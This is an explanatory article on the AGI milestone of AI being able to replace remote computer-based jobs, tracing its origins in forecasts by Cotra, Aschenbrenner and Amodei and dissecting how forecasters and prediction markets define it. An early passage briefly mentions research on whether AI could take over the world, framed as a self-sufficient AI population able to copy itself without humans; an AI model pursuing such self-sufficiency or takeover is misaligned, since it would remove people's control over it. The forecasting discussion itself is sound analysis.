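# Automation of Remote and Computer-Based Work as an AGI Milestone

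## What the milestone is and the terms it uses

The milestone is the point at which AI can do any job that a person can do remotely with a computer and an internet connection. Many forecasters use it as their working definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term for AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. Such an AI is often called a "drop-in remote worker" because it could take a remote employee's place, with the same tools, instructions and supervision, without the firm having to reorganize. The wording of the milestone varies among forecasters. In a typical version, from the 2023 written dialogue *AI Timelines*, the forecasters Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil estimated the year by which AI systems could replace 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed then.

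Forecasters need a milestone like this because nobody can check a forecast of "AGI" until the forecaster says what would count. Two people may predict the same year but mean different events, or disagree about the year only because they define AGI differently. In January 2026, Cotra discussed one such dispute in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. The commentator Dean Ball had claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest large model, met OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Cotra disagreed, but she didn't find the argument very interesting. She said that phrases like "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" are so loose that people interpret them in very different ways. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng complained that businesses promising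 AGI within a few quarters usually do so by setting a lower standard for it.

The right milestone depends on the purpose of the forecast. Cotra studies whether AI could take over the world, so she proposed forecasting the arrival of a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems and machinery that could keep copying themselves if all humans died. That would require mines, chip factories, power stations and robots to run them. The remote-work milestone requires none of these and is closer to ordinary questions about jobs and output. The moderator of *AI Timelines* chose it "to keep things grounded" but admitted it was a very imperfect stand-in for the risks the participants cared about.

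### Jobs, tasks and remote work

A job is the whole post a person holds, such as an accountant's, and a task is one activity within it, such as preparing a tax return. Researchers who want a list of tasks usually turn to O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. Its public site, O\*NET OnLine, lists 29 tasks for accountants and auditors. Many can be done entirely on a computer, such as preparing adjusting journal entries, reconciling differences between accounts, computing taxes owed and processing invoices. Others require the accountant to be there in person, such as inspecting cash on hand or examining inventory to verify the ledger. One entry covers audits "on-site, by correspondence, or by summoning taxpayer to office", so a single task can include both remote and in-person work.

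The research organisation Epoch AI draws that line by defining remote work as work that a person can do entirely from home with digital tools, a computer and an internet connection. A remote task is a single activity that fits this definition, and a fully remote job consists entirely of remote tasks. The accountant in the example has a fully remote job, because her employer sends somebody else to count the stock. If a colleague with the same title spends one week a quarter in the warehouse, the colleague's job isn't fully remote, even though most of it consists of the same remote tasks. An AI that could do every remote task could do all of the first accountant's work and most of her colleague's, but only the first accountant's job would count towards the 99%.

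Epoch AI treats the task as a more basic unit than the occupation. Different occupations share tasks (bookkeepers, among others, process invoices). Automation usually takes over an occupation's tasks gradually, leaving the rest to people, and rarely makes the whole occupation obsolete at once.

Forecasts can differ by decades depending on whether the question is about tasks or occupations, even though a machine that can do every task in an accountant's job can presumably do the job. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would do the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

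Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations and forgotten it when they thought about tasks. The occupation questions also began with particular cases, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made people more cautious. The gap remained in the newest round of the survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business press, the two years were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. AI researchers, when asked, mostly do not infer that AI will do the jobs from the claim that it will do the tasks.

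### Automatable and automated

If an AI can prepare every return the accountant prepares, as accurately and for less money, her work is automatable. It becomes automated when her firm hands the returns over to the AI. The firm may not have done so because the partners don't trust the system, clients want a person to call, a regulator requires a licensed accountant's signature, or nobody has connected the AI to the firm's files.

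The milestone is about what AI *could* do. Grace and colleagues included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" in both of their questions. They counted an individual task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could implement it in less than a year, whether or not the lab would choose to. Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind took the same approach in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). According to the summary in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they count the potential to substitute for human labour as enough, because legal, ethical and safety concerns can keep a capable system from being used.

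Even careful readers easily miss this distinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, describes the all-occupations forecast in the Grace survey as requiring economic deployment, although respondents were told to ignore deployment when answering that question. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents made the same mistake.

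Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in a July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference that companies cannot reach any milestone in the lab that will suddenly put everyone out of work. He published the keynote as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). A forecaster can agree with him and still give a date for the remote-work milestone, so long as it is the date when the work becomes "automatable". His objection applies when someone reads that date as the year the layoffs will arrive.

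Defining the milestone by what is feasible makes it harder to measure, though ease of measurement was what made it attractive. Employment statistics give some indication of what firms have automated, but no statistics cover what firms could automate and haven't. Finding that out requires trials. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) ran trials of individual tasks in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They derived more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O\*NET and collected over 60,000 evaluations of AI performance from experienced workers. These evaluations provide a lot of evidence about text-based tasks, but less about whether AI could do a whole job, such as an accountant's.

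Ng's proposal is closer to a real job. An AI or a skilled professional would get a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. A judge would then design several days of work without revealing it in advance, for instance training as a call-centre operator and then taking real calls with feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. Since the judge can set any task, developers can't tune a model to a published question set. For the accountant, the judge might set two days of learning the firm's books and then a month-end close. The test is sensible for one job, but running it for enough jobs to support a claim about 99% of them would be a very large undertaking.

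### Median years and conditional forecasts

A forecaster usually spreads probability over many years. The median year is the year by which the accumulated probability reaches 50%, so the forecaster considers the event as likely to come before it as after. For example, in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), an employee asked AI agents to copy a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack and to Epoch's own website. The agents failed, and one invented footnotes. The employee then put the chance of success at about 10% by the end of 2026 and 50% by around mid-2028, the median date in this forecast.

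Mid-2028 is the median of the forecast, which is also consistent with the agents succeeding in 2027 or 2030. The most likely year may be earlier than the median, because forecasts about AI often have a long tail into the distant future.

A group also has a median, which is the answer of the person in the middle. In *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo's own median for the 99% question was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40, so the group's median is 13. The average is 19 because Erdil's answer pulls it up. All three answered the same question, so the tenfold spread can't be due to them having different milestones in mind.

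Grace and colleagues asked each survey respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and took the year at which the average crossed 50%. The question format greatly affected the results. Respondents given probabilities and asked for years put the 50% point for "every task" 17 years away, while those given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. A median year is therefore useful but imprecise.

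A conditional forecast is a forecast on the assumption that something else holds. The 2047 figure is conditional because Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Someone who thought a great war fairly likely might have accepted 2047 under that assumption and named a much later year without it.

The other two participants in the dialogue relied on models that date advanced AI by estimating how much computing power it needs and when that much will be available. Erdil gave a 50% chance that such a model would turn out to have captured most of what mattered. If he were sure of it, he said, he would probably end up agreeing with Cotra about remote jobs. If it was wrong, he expected the milestone much later. Suppose the chance of the milestone by Cotra's median year is 50% if the model is right and 10% (an invented figure)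 if it is wrong. Erdil's overall chance for that year is then the average of the two, 30%, so his median falls well after Cotra's even if they agree about what happens when the model is right.

### Why forecasters like this definition

Much of the milestone's appeal is that it needs no theory of intelligence. Other definitions need something like one. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets out tasks that test the specific cognitive abilities of a well-educated person, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match. Both require someone to decide first what human cognition consists of and which parts matter. The accountant's employer can judge the work without deciding this, by checking whether the books balance and the returns went in on time. The drawback is that if an AI fails at the accountant's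 job, the failure doesn't show which ability it lacked. *A Definition of AGI* acknowledges the opposite weakness, that its measurements do not directly predict automation.

Human workers also provide a basis for comparison, because people are already paid to do the work, at a known standard and price. An earlier survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used this comparison to define its milestone as machines collectively doing more than 90% of O\*NET's tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Ng compares machines with a skilled worker instead, which is a harder test.

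The milestone leaves out physical work. A remote accountant's employer receives emails, spreadsheets and a voice on calls, all of which software can produce. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of the assumptions behind AGI talk, finds the exclusion of physical work "particularly mysterious", because physical tasks are on the face of it no harder to define and measure than mental ones. It calls the preference for mental tasks a value judgement that can influence which systems people build. The point about measurement seems right, since checking a robot's count of warehouse stock is about as easy as checking a ledger. But forecasters can also point out that robotics has progressed more slowly, so AI may take over a large share of knowledge work before physical jobs. That is a good reason to give remote work its own forecast date, but a weaker reason to call the result "general".

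The accountant's own case is fairly clear, but many related questions aren't. Someone has to decide whether her colleague's job counts, and whether "remote jobs" means the jobs of 2023 or whatever people are doing from home when the AI arrives. How much of the economy's paid work this covers and what "replace" means are separate questions. An AI might do each of her tasks on request, for example, while the firm still needs someone to notice which tasks need doing. Another question is what an AI that met the milestone would still be unable to do.

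## Where the remote-worker definition came from and how it spread

### Turing's typed test

The idea of judging machines without regard to their bodies is much older than remote work on a laptop. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", published in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing dismissed the question "Can machines think?" as too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in another room and must work out which is which. Ideally, Turing wrote, a teleprinter would connect the rooms, so that the interrogator couldn't see, touch or hear either player. He thought the new question had the advantage of drawing "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man".

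Part of Turing's reasoning was that a machine shouldn't be penalised for doing badly in a beauty contest, any more than a man should be for losing a race against an aeroplane. He also expected typed questions to cover almost any subject an interrogator might raise. At the end of the paper he hoped that machines would eventually compete with men "in all purely intellectual fields", which is close to what forecasters now mean by the remote-work milestone.

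Turing's game still tests something different from a job. In his sample exchange, a player takes about thirty seconds to add two five-digit numbers and gets the sum wrong. That helps if the aim is to pass for a person, but an employer would not want it from an accountant. Employers communicate with remote staff through a channel not much wider than Turing's teleprinter, but whether a worker seems human is a secondary concern for them. Forecasters later began judging machines by their usefulness as remote workers because they needed to connect what a machine can do with what happens to the economy.

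### Cotra's virtual human

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra was working at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on risks from AI. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether the chance of "transformative AI" within ten to twenty years was in the tens of percent, because the answer would affect how much it spent on AI and how specific its bets could be. Transformative AI meant AI with as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. In an interview on Filan's AI risk podcast (2021), Cotra explained that she made this precise by requiring economic growth to become ten times faster, so that the economy would double in about two and a half years instead of twenty-five. Defining transformative AI by its effects avoided arguments about whether the AI had feelings or could love, much as Turing's game avoided arguments about the word "think".

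The drawback, as Filan pointed out, is that the definition doesn't describe what the machine would be like. Cotra needed a description because her forecast depended on the computing power it would take to train a single model which, copied and used everywhere, would have this effect. Nobody knew how large such a model had to be, so she imagined a "virtual human" that could do the range of things a worker can do remotely, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She thought such a model would be transformative if somebody trained it today, and one can at least try to estimate the computing power of a human brain.

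Cotra's estimate started with the brain, which has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, each firing about once a second. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had judged each firing to be worth one to ten arithmetic operations, which gives a central figure of about 10^15 operations a second. Cotra divided this by ten because a transformative model could be less capable than a person in some respects. She then multiplied it by about a hundred because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones (she compared cameras with eyes). This gave her a central guess of about 10^16 operations a second for the computing power needed to run the model. The computation needed to *train* it was far less certain, with a range of about 22 orders of magnitude.

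Cotra therefore used the remote worker as a reference point in 2020 and 2021, and wasn't forecasting its arrival as such. She told Filan that being a virtual human seemed sufficient but not quite necessary for a model to be transformative. She thought the first transformative model would probably be superhuman at some things and have gaps elsewhere, because matching a person exactly is "a really particular target".

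*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) describes two kinds of model that would be transformative. One could automate so many jobs that large parts of the economy started to grow at the speed of AI workers, and it would have to be a fairly close substitute for an arbitrary human. The other, an "automated scientist/engineer", could make research on other powerful technologies much more than ten times faster. Cotra thought both would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Her example of inefficient learning was GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model. Its training text would have taken a person about 3,000 years to read, yet it was much less useful than a person in virtually every job that consists of working with language. A new accountant, by comparison, learns a firm's habits in a few weeks from very little evidence, and an AI that can't do this isn't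 a substitute for her.

Cotra's forecast covered manual work as well as desk work. She listed customer service, personal assistance and research assistance among the kinds of work that neural networks might take over with fairly short training tasks, along with painting, gluing, folding and tying knots in factories. She used "remotely" in an example of what would be enough, not to limit the forecast.

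### The 99% question

The remote worker became the forecasting target in November 2023, when Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, put the 99% question to the three participants in *AI Timelines*. He said he had stolen its wording, "replace 99% of current fully remote jobs", from a slide deck on AI forecasting that Cotra had shared. Cotra was therefore the source of both versions, but the 2023 question adds a percentage and a fixed stock of jobs to the earlier virtual human, and drops any mention of cost or speed. Habryka introduced the question as a practical definition of "transformative AI", although Cotra had earlier treated the remote worker as more than transformative AI strictly required.

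Habryka wanted to find out why three people who had each spent hundreds of hours on the subject disagreed so much. Cotra suspected that Kokotajlo generally preferred to focus on a weaker endpoint than she did, for what she called sociological reasons. She noted that a shared question about remote jobs should remove this difference, but doubted that it did so completely. Habryka guessed that the remote-job milestone is further off than what most people mean when they talk about their AI "timelines".

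He had also asked in what year humanity or its descendants would use a thousand times as much energy as in 2023. Erdil was generally sceptical of arguments that lead to wild conclusions, such as energy use growing a thousandfold in a decade or two. The participants soon agreed to discuss the remote jobs first, and Erdil said he was sceptical there too, but less so. Forecasters have probably kept the remote-work question in good part because a sceptic can discuss the very large change it describes without first accepting a picture of the far future.

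The dialogue also shows how expectations about the technology had changed. Cotra said that in 2019 and 2020, training large language models on short tasks and then tinkering with them had looked like one of several possibilities. By 2023 it looked to her like the default, and she and Kokotajlo were both picturing "agents built from LLMs, more or less". Such agents already use software and read messages, so it is easy to imagine one on a company's staff.

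### Aschenbrenner's new hire

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He expected that by about 2027 companies would be able to take on an AI much as they take on a new employee. It would go through onboarding, message its colleagues on Slack, use the firm's software, and spend the equivalent of several weeks completing a large project on its own. He called this a "drop-in remote worker", and the phrase is still associated with him.

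The computing power used in training was growing quickly and algorithms were becoming more efficient, and he thought these trends together would produce another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He added a third source of progress, which he called "unhobbling". He thought chatbots were already much more capable than their usefulness suggested, because developers hadn't yet removed some fairly simple obstacles. He named three that kept a chatbot from doing the job of a remote worker.

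One was context. GPT-4 was in the position of a clever recruit who had walked in five minutes earlier and hadn't read the company's documents, looked through old messages or talked to anyone. Aschenbrenner expected models that could take in very long texts to solve much of this, since a developer could simply give them everything. (Cotra's worry about learning on the job is close to this one, but she had thought that it might take a long and expensive kind of training to fix.)

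Another was time to think. Models then produced a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) on a problem before answering. Aschenbrenner assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, so a few hundred tokens equal a few minutes' work. At that rate, a 40-hour week is 240,000 tokens and a project of several months is millions. If developers could teach models to plan, notice errors and stay on course over millions of tokens, the models could take on whole projects as well as single questions.

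The last obstacle was that chatbots could only exchange text with users and could not use a computer themselves. Aschenbrenner expected models that handle images, sound and text to join video calls, look things up, send emails, read shared documents and use the firm's applications. These are ordinary tasks for a remote employee, and they make the vague idea of a more capable AI into a list of things developers might build next.

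Aschenbrenner didn't attach a percentage of jobs to the phrase, and his argument didn't need one. AI researchers mostly read, code, run experiments and discuss results, so a good enough remote worker could do their job too. A laboratory could then run very many copies to speed up AI research. He argued that this would take AI from human level to far beyond it, and he based the national-security warnings that took up much of the series on this argument. He used "drop-in" to make a separate claim, that firms would find such a worker easy to adopt.

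### Amodei's list of interfaces

Four months later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described a similar worker in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about how much good AI could do, for instance in medicine. He preferred the term "powerful AI" because he thought "AGI" had picked up too much baggage from science fiction. The system he describes has all the interfaces "available to a human working virtually", including text, audio, video, control of a mouse and keyboard, and access to the internet.

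The description also says that the AI can take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and do them as "a smart employee" would, asking for clarification when it needs it. It can give directions to people, order materials and direct experiments, so a system with no body can get quite a lot of physical work done, provided that people or machines carry out its instructions. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reproduced the description in a post about Anthropic's prediction of when such a system would arrive.

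Amodei's standard is much higher than that of Cotra's 2023 question. His system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and does all of these tasks better than the most capable humans in the world. An AI that matched ordinary remote accountants, programmers and support staff could satisfy Cotra's question and still fall far short of his standard. He compares the system to an employee because it works over long periods, with the usual tools and mostly unsupervised. Anthropic repeated much of the description in its March 2025 recommendations to the White House, which said that it expected systems like this in late 2026 or early 2027. By then the list served as a forecast that people could check, so outside groups began to examine it line by line.

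### A market that needed a rule

The vagueness of "AGI" was also a problem for anyone who wanted to bet on it. Cotra told Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, about a panel she had been on with people who expected AI to match the best human experts at everything within five years, and to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten. When she asked some of them how both could be true, they questioned what AGI really means and suggested that it more or less exists already.

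On the prediction site Manifold, the creator of a market on the year AGI will arrive adopted Aschenbrenner's phrase to avoid this. He observed that AI kept gaining abilities he would once have thought required AGI, such as solving very hard mathematics problems and explaining jokes, and that people had once said the same about grandmaster chess. He didn't want the market to resolve "yes" on a technicality. He also wanted to allow for AGI arriving without drastically changing the world, which a definition based on economic growth, like Cotra's, would have ruled out. He thought a drop-in remote worker struck the right balance, and he explicitly left out any requirement for physical abilities.

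He still needed rules, and he told people not to trade until they had helped him write some. An AI that is both slower and more expensive than a person doesn't count. One that is cheaper but slower, or faster but more expensive, counts once it "commonly" makes sense to use it instead of hiring someone. These rules restored cost and speed, which had been part of Cotra's virtual human but were dropped from the 2023 question.

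The creator also made passing a long, adversarial Turing test necessary but not sufficient. The interviews had to last at least two hours, with judges who have doctorates in AI and human competitors who have doctorates in science or engineering. Passing isn't sufficient because an AI might keep up a conversation for two hours and then lose track of it, which would make it a poor employee. A commenter objected that the test shouldn't be necessary either, since an honest AI would admit to being a machine and fail. The creator suggested having the human players pretend to be machines too. The commenter replied that this was now far from a simple test and that nobody would ever run it.

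Another participant posted criteria that Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had drafted. To qualify, an AI would have to complete at least 90% of its assigned tasks with no more supervision than an average worker, in at least three kinds of office work. The creator liked the draft but hoped to avoid that much detail, and proposed asking whether bosses who hire for remote positions generally prefer the AI. This test is simpler, but it depends on someone selling the AI as a product, whereas Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil had been asking about capability. The creator was inclined not to count an AI that was capable in principle but that nobody had packaged as a worker.

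### Virtual colleagues for sale

AI companies began describing their systems as coworkers at about the same time. In a February 2025 blog post preparing people for a product, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked readers to imagine a software-engineering agent as a "real-but-relatively-junior virtual coworker" that would need a lot of supervision and be surprisingly bad at some things. He then asked them to imagine a million of these agents. That April, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of security, told Axios that he expected AI employees with their own roles, memories, company accounts and passwords to appear on corporate networks within a year. He was warning security departments that they would have to decide what these employees could log in to, which is rarely an issue with chatbots.

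In July 2026, technology writer Miessler (2026) defined AGI in *I Think AGI Just Happened* as an AI system that can replace an average knowledge worker, and said he was "85% sure" that Anthropic's new product, Claude Tag, met the definition. In November 2023 he had given AGI a 60% chance of arriving in 2025 and a 90% chance by 2028, and in March 2026 he had predicted that a commercial product able to replace knowledge workers would appear that year or the next.

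Claude Tag is an integration, not a new model. A company installs it in Slack and connects it to its code, documents, data and ticketing system. Anyone in a channel can then assign it work. Anthropic's examples include reproducing a software bug, proposing a fix and asking the responsible engineer to review it, and posting a summary of the sales pipeline every Monday. According to Miessler, Anthropic told customers in a webinar to brief it "like a capable new hire". Claude Tag clearly resembles Aschenbrenner's worker, who also uses Slack.

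Miessler calls this AGI because it removes the obstacles to replacing people with AI. Companies had wanted to do this for some time, he argues, but they couldn't describe the work well enough to hand it over, and the AI lacked access to their tools. His main illustration is Chris, an administrator who has been with his company for 13 years. A manager tells Claude Tag to read all of Chris's emails, documents and meeting transcripts, work out what he does and schedule tasks that do it better. Claude Tag finishes in 37 minutes, and the manager has replaced Chris with one prompt.

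Chris and the reply the manager receives are invented, however. Miessler based his judgement on the product's documentation and the webinar, and he reports no trial comparing Claude Tag's results with those of a real person whose job it took over. Anthropic's examples are single tasks, and in the bug example a human engineer still reviews the work. The advice about the new hire ends with an instruction to "verify the result". Miessler may still be right about the average knowledge worker, but his confidence rests mostly on the product's design, which does resemble what people had been describing.

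Miessler's date is also odd, because he writes that a company with a team of experts willing to spend weeks assembling the context could have done everything in the Chris story a few months earlier. If so, the work was automatable before Claude Tag existed, and the product only made it cheaper and easier to hand over. July 2026 could be the right date under the Manifold creator's rule that an unpackaged AI doesn't count yet, but not under the 2023 question, because any change in capability would have come earlier. Replacing one average knowledge worker is also a much smaller achievement than being able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs.

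## What the definition requires, clause by clause

In *AI Timelines*, Habryka asked when AI would be "able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs". Other forecasters have changed nearly every part of that phrase. Some lower the share, some count different jobs or require the AI to beat an expert, and some add conditions about cost or supervision.

### The share, and why the last few percent matter

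Nikola Jurkovic, an intern at the AI evaluation organisation METR, polled its staff on when AI could automate 95% of the fully remote jobs of 2023. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander used 90% and counted "knowledge work jobs" instead of remote ones. A commenter on an AI forum in 2026 preferred 50% and thought that even 10% would change a lot. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research forecast when AIs would be capable enough to automate "virtually all remote workers", without giving a percentage.

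If all fully remote jobs were ranked by how hard they are for AI, a forecaster who chose a 50% threshold would be predicting when AI will reach the middle of the ranking. One who chose 99% would be predicting when AI will be able to do all but the hardest 1% of jobs, and that date depends little on how soon AI masters the easier half. If 3% of remote jobs involve software projects that take a skilled programmer a week or more, and AI can't finish those projects, it can't meet the 99% threshold but could still meet a 95% one.

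In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and his colleagues forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks". A reader told them that the definition was useless until someone put a number on "virtually". The reader compared it to predicting when spaceships will go "almost" the speed of light, since reaching 99% of it is much harder than reaching 98%.

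The difficulty of automating jobs doesn't follow a formula like the one for the reader's spaceship, which needs about one and a half times as much kinetic energy at 99% of the speed of light as at 98%. The hardest 1% of jobs might be unusual ones that need slightly more of the abilities AI already has, in which case AI could get from 98% to 99% in months. Or they might all depend on an ability that AI lacks altogether, and then reaching 99% would have to wait until somebody works out how to provide it.

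In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tried to estimate a much wider gap, the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. In this framework, capabilities rise continuously with more computing power and better algorithms, so it is not well suited to modeling a case where one missing ability delays full automation for decades.

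Davidson also weighted each task by its economic value in 2020, whereas the 99% question counts jobs, so a data-entry clerk's job counts as much as that of a computer chip's lead designer. The remaining 1% could include most of the people who do AI research remotely, and an AI that failed at all their jobs would still qualify.

A reader of Jurkovic's poll made a related complaint that the 95% version doesn't single out the abilities that worry people most, such as AI research and anything relevant to national security. The reader also suspected that people disagree about how hard remote jobs are, because some think many of them are basically worthless and could already be done by AI. That disagreement matters less as the required share of jobs rises. If half of all remote jobs were trivial, AI would already have passed the 10% milestone, but the date for 95% would still depend on the hard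 jobs.

No percentage is a natural threshold. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defined the nearly full automation of AI research without counting jobs. AI research meets her definition if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and see its rate of progress fall by less than 25%. She called the 25% "pretty arbitrary" and noted that a different number would make the milestone more or less extreme.

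### Which jobs count, and from which year

"Fully remote jobs" could mean the jobs that people do from home now, or all the jobs that they could do from home. The narrow reading excludes an accountant who commutes only because her manager wants her in the office, although her job is no harder for an AI than the same job done from home. It would also let the milestone move whenever companies changed their office policies. The wider reading is more sensible, and the economists Dingel and Neiman, whose work Epoch AI describes, used it to classify jobs. They judged whether somebody could do a job entirely from home using survey answers about working conditions, such as how often people use email or work outdoors.

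The scope of "knowledge work" is also disputed. One reader of Astral Codex Ten asked whether plumbing counts, since a plumber needs a lot of knowledge but also has to climb under the house. The reader thought that even a psychiatrist, who has no physical tasks, would be very hard to replace with a robot that said all the same things. If the term covers only work that needs knowledge and nothing else, the reader suggested, such jobs may be easy to automate, but there may be fewer of them than people assume. Davidson's unit, "cognitive tasks", is broader still if it includes the thinking part of physical jobs, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak, though not the climb under the house.

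The word "current" in the 99% question fixes the list of jobs as it stood in 2023, and Jurkovic wrote the same year into his definition. The forum commenter who preferred 50% gave no year, and another commenter explained why that was a problem. AI agents of late 2025 could have done many of the jobs posted in 2022 on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. But most people now try ChatGPT before they post a job, so those jobs have disappeared, and the remaining ones need something a client can't get from a $20 subscription. This claim about clients was an impression, not based on a count, but the mechanism is plausible, and the commenter who preferred 50% conceded that the definition needed work.

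Without a fixed year, the milestone can move further away as AI improves. The reply allowed for an exception if AI went from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything within a short time, because organisations couldn't adapt quickly enough for the list of jobs to change.

Freezing the list has drawbacks too. Ten years on, a judge would have to decide whether AI can do jobs that nobody holds any more, with no current workers to compare it to. The milestone could also pass while millions of people still worked remotely, in jobs that didn't exist in 2023. Even so, a forecaster can tell what the question means if the list is frozen, but not if it keeps changing as AI changes which jobs exist.

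Greenblatt's forecast of how much AI will speed up AI research uses as its baseline people who had only the AI systems publicly available in January 2023. His forecast about remote workers has no such baseline, so anyone comparing it with the 99% question has to guess whether he meant the remote workers of 2023, of early 2025 (when he wrote), or of the year the AI arrives.

### How good, how fast and at what price

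Habryka presumably uses "replace" to mean that the AI must do the job about as well as the person who has it. On a literal reading, an AI that matches the median accountant could replace only half of all accountants without some loss of quality. Replacing 99% of them would take an AI better than nearly everyone in the profession. Hardly anyone can have meant this, because firms usually replace an excellent accountant with somebody closer to the average, and most people would accept the same from an AI.

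The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives one of the most exact definitions. In every primarily non-physical occupation, the AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The comparison uses professionals' performance in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as people get better at their jobs with AI's help. Instead of running thousands of comparisons, the institute asked its panel of experts when more than half of them would agree that such an AI exists.

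Cotra's highest standard, "top-human-expert-dominating AI", is far above that. It requires an AI to beat the world's leading expert in every field, so the AI would be a better physicist than Einstein and better at statecraft than Kissinger. An AI could replace every remote accountant in the world and still fall far short of this standard.

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo doubted that the exact expert threshold would make much difference, but he thought it important to compare AI with experts rather than laypeople, who have very little experience of most tasks. Beating "most humans" at chess or coding is not a well-defined achievement, since most humans can barely do either. The remote-work milestone largely avoids this problem because it compares AI with paid workers.

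Price and speed are separate conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute allows an AI to cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) requires an AI to beat people on quality, speed and cost together. An AI that keeps perfect books for three times a bookkeeper's wage would fail FutureSearch's condition but fall within the institute's limit, although few firms would want it. FutureSearch used its definition to put many researchers' forecasts on one chart, and admitted that for some of them this was "a bit of a stretch". Part of any difference between two lines on the chart may therefore come from differences in wording.

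Cotra thinks the exact budget rarely matters. She argues that an AI either can't do a task at any realistic price or can do it far more cheaply than a person. In doubtful cases she lets the AI spend about what one would pay a human. Ngo made a similar argument about computing power. They are probably right about tasks like preparing a tax return, but for some tasks speed matters too. An AI support agent that needs ten minutes to answer each remark can't hold a telephone conversation, however little it costs.

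### How much help the AI may have

The forum commenter's definition is unusually clear about how much help the AI may have. It may get a lot of help with setup, but it must then do the worker's job with about as much oversight and context as a human contractor would get. It may also depend on software that it couldn't have built, so Claude Opus 4.5 would count if it could do the job inside Claude Code, the program that Anthropic built around its models.

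Drawing the line between setup and supervision seems sensible, because developers can do the setup once and sell the result to thousands of firms, whereas each firm pays for supervision every day. Suppose a bookkeeper costs $40 an hour and an AI does an hour of the same work for $2, but someone paid $40 an hour has to spend half an hour checking it. The firm pays $22 and still employs someone who understands bookkeeping. The Forecasting Research Institute's cost limit applies only to running the AI, so it excludes the $20 of checking.

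Whether an AI counts as "drop-in" also depends on how much supervision it needs. A trader on Manifold's *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?* expected AI to need much more feedback than a new employee. The trader thought companies might have to keep detailed files describing each role, with many example situations, and employ people to correct the files when the AI made mistakes. The trader didn't consider this a drop-in replacement and bet against one being developed by the deadline. Such an AI might still satisfy the 99% question, which doesn't limit how much a firm may have to reorganize.

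An AI might also get help from other AIs. Habryka asked about "AI systems", so a firm could use one for bookkeeping and another for coding. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* allows AGI to consist of many systems too. The Forecasting Research Institute's wording, "a commercially available AI system", suggests a single system, which would be harder to build if the skills don't combine easily.

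### "Could replace" and "has replaced"

Most versions require only that AI *could* do the work, but forecasters differ on how widely available it must be. The Manifold market on drop-in workers counts an AI that a company uses only internally, as long as the public knows about it. If Aschenbrenner gives his own verdict, the market follows it. Some traders were unsure what would count, and one asked whether a demonstration or a service that firms can rent would be enough, or whether AI must have replaced half of all knowledge workers. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires the AI to be on sale but doesn't require anyone to buy it.

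Manifold's *Will AI automate all remote jobs* has a much stricter rule. To resolve "yes", AI must already have automated every remote job that the law doesn't reserve for people, with the systems deployed at scale and no human needed for any part of the work. The result therefore depends partly on how quickly the slowest employers adopt AI, and the market could resolve "no" even in a year when AI was better than people at everything.

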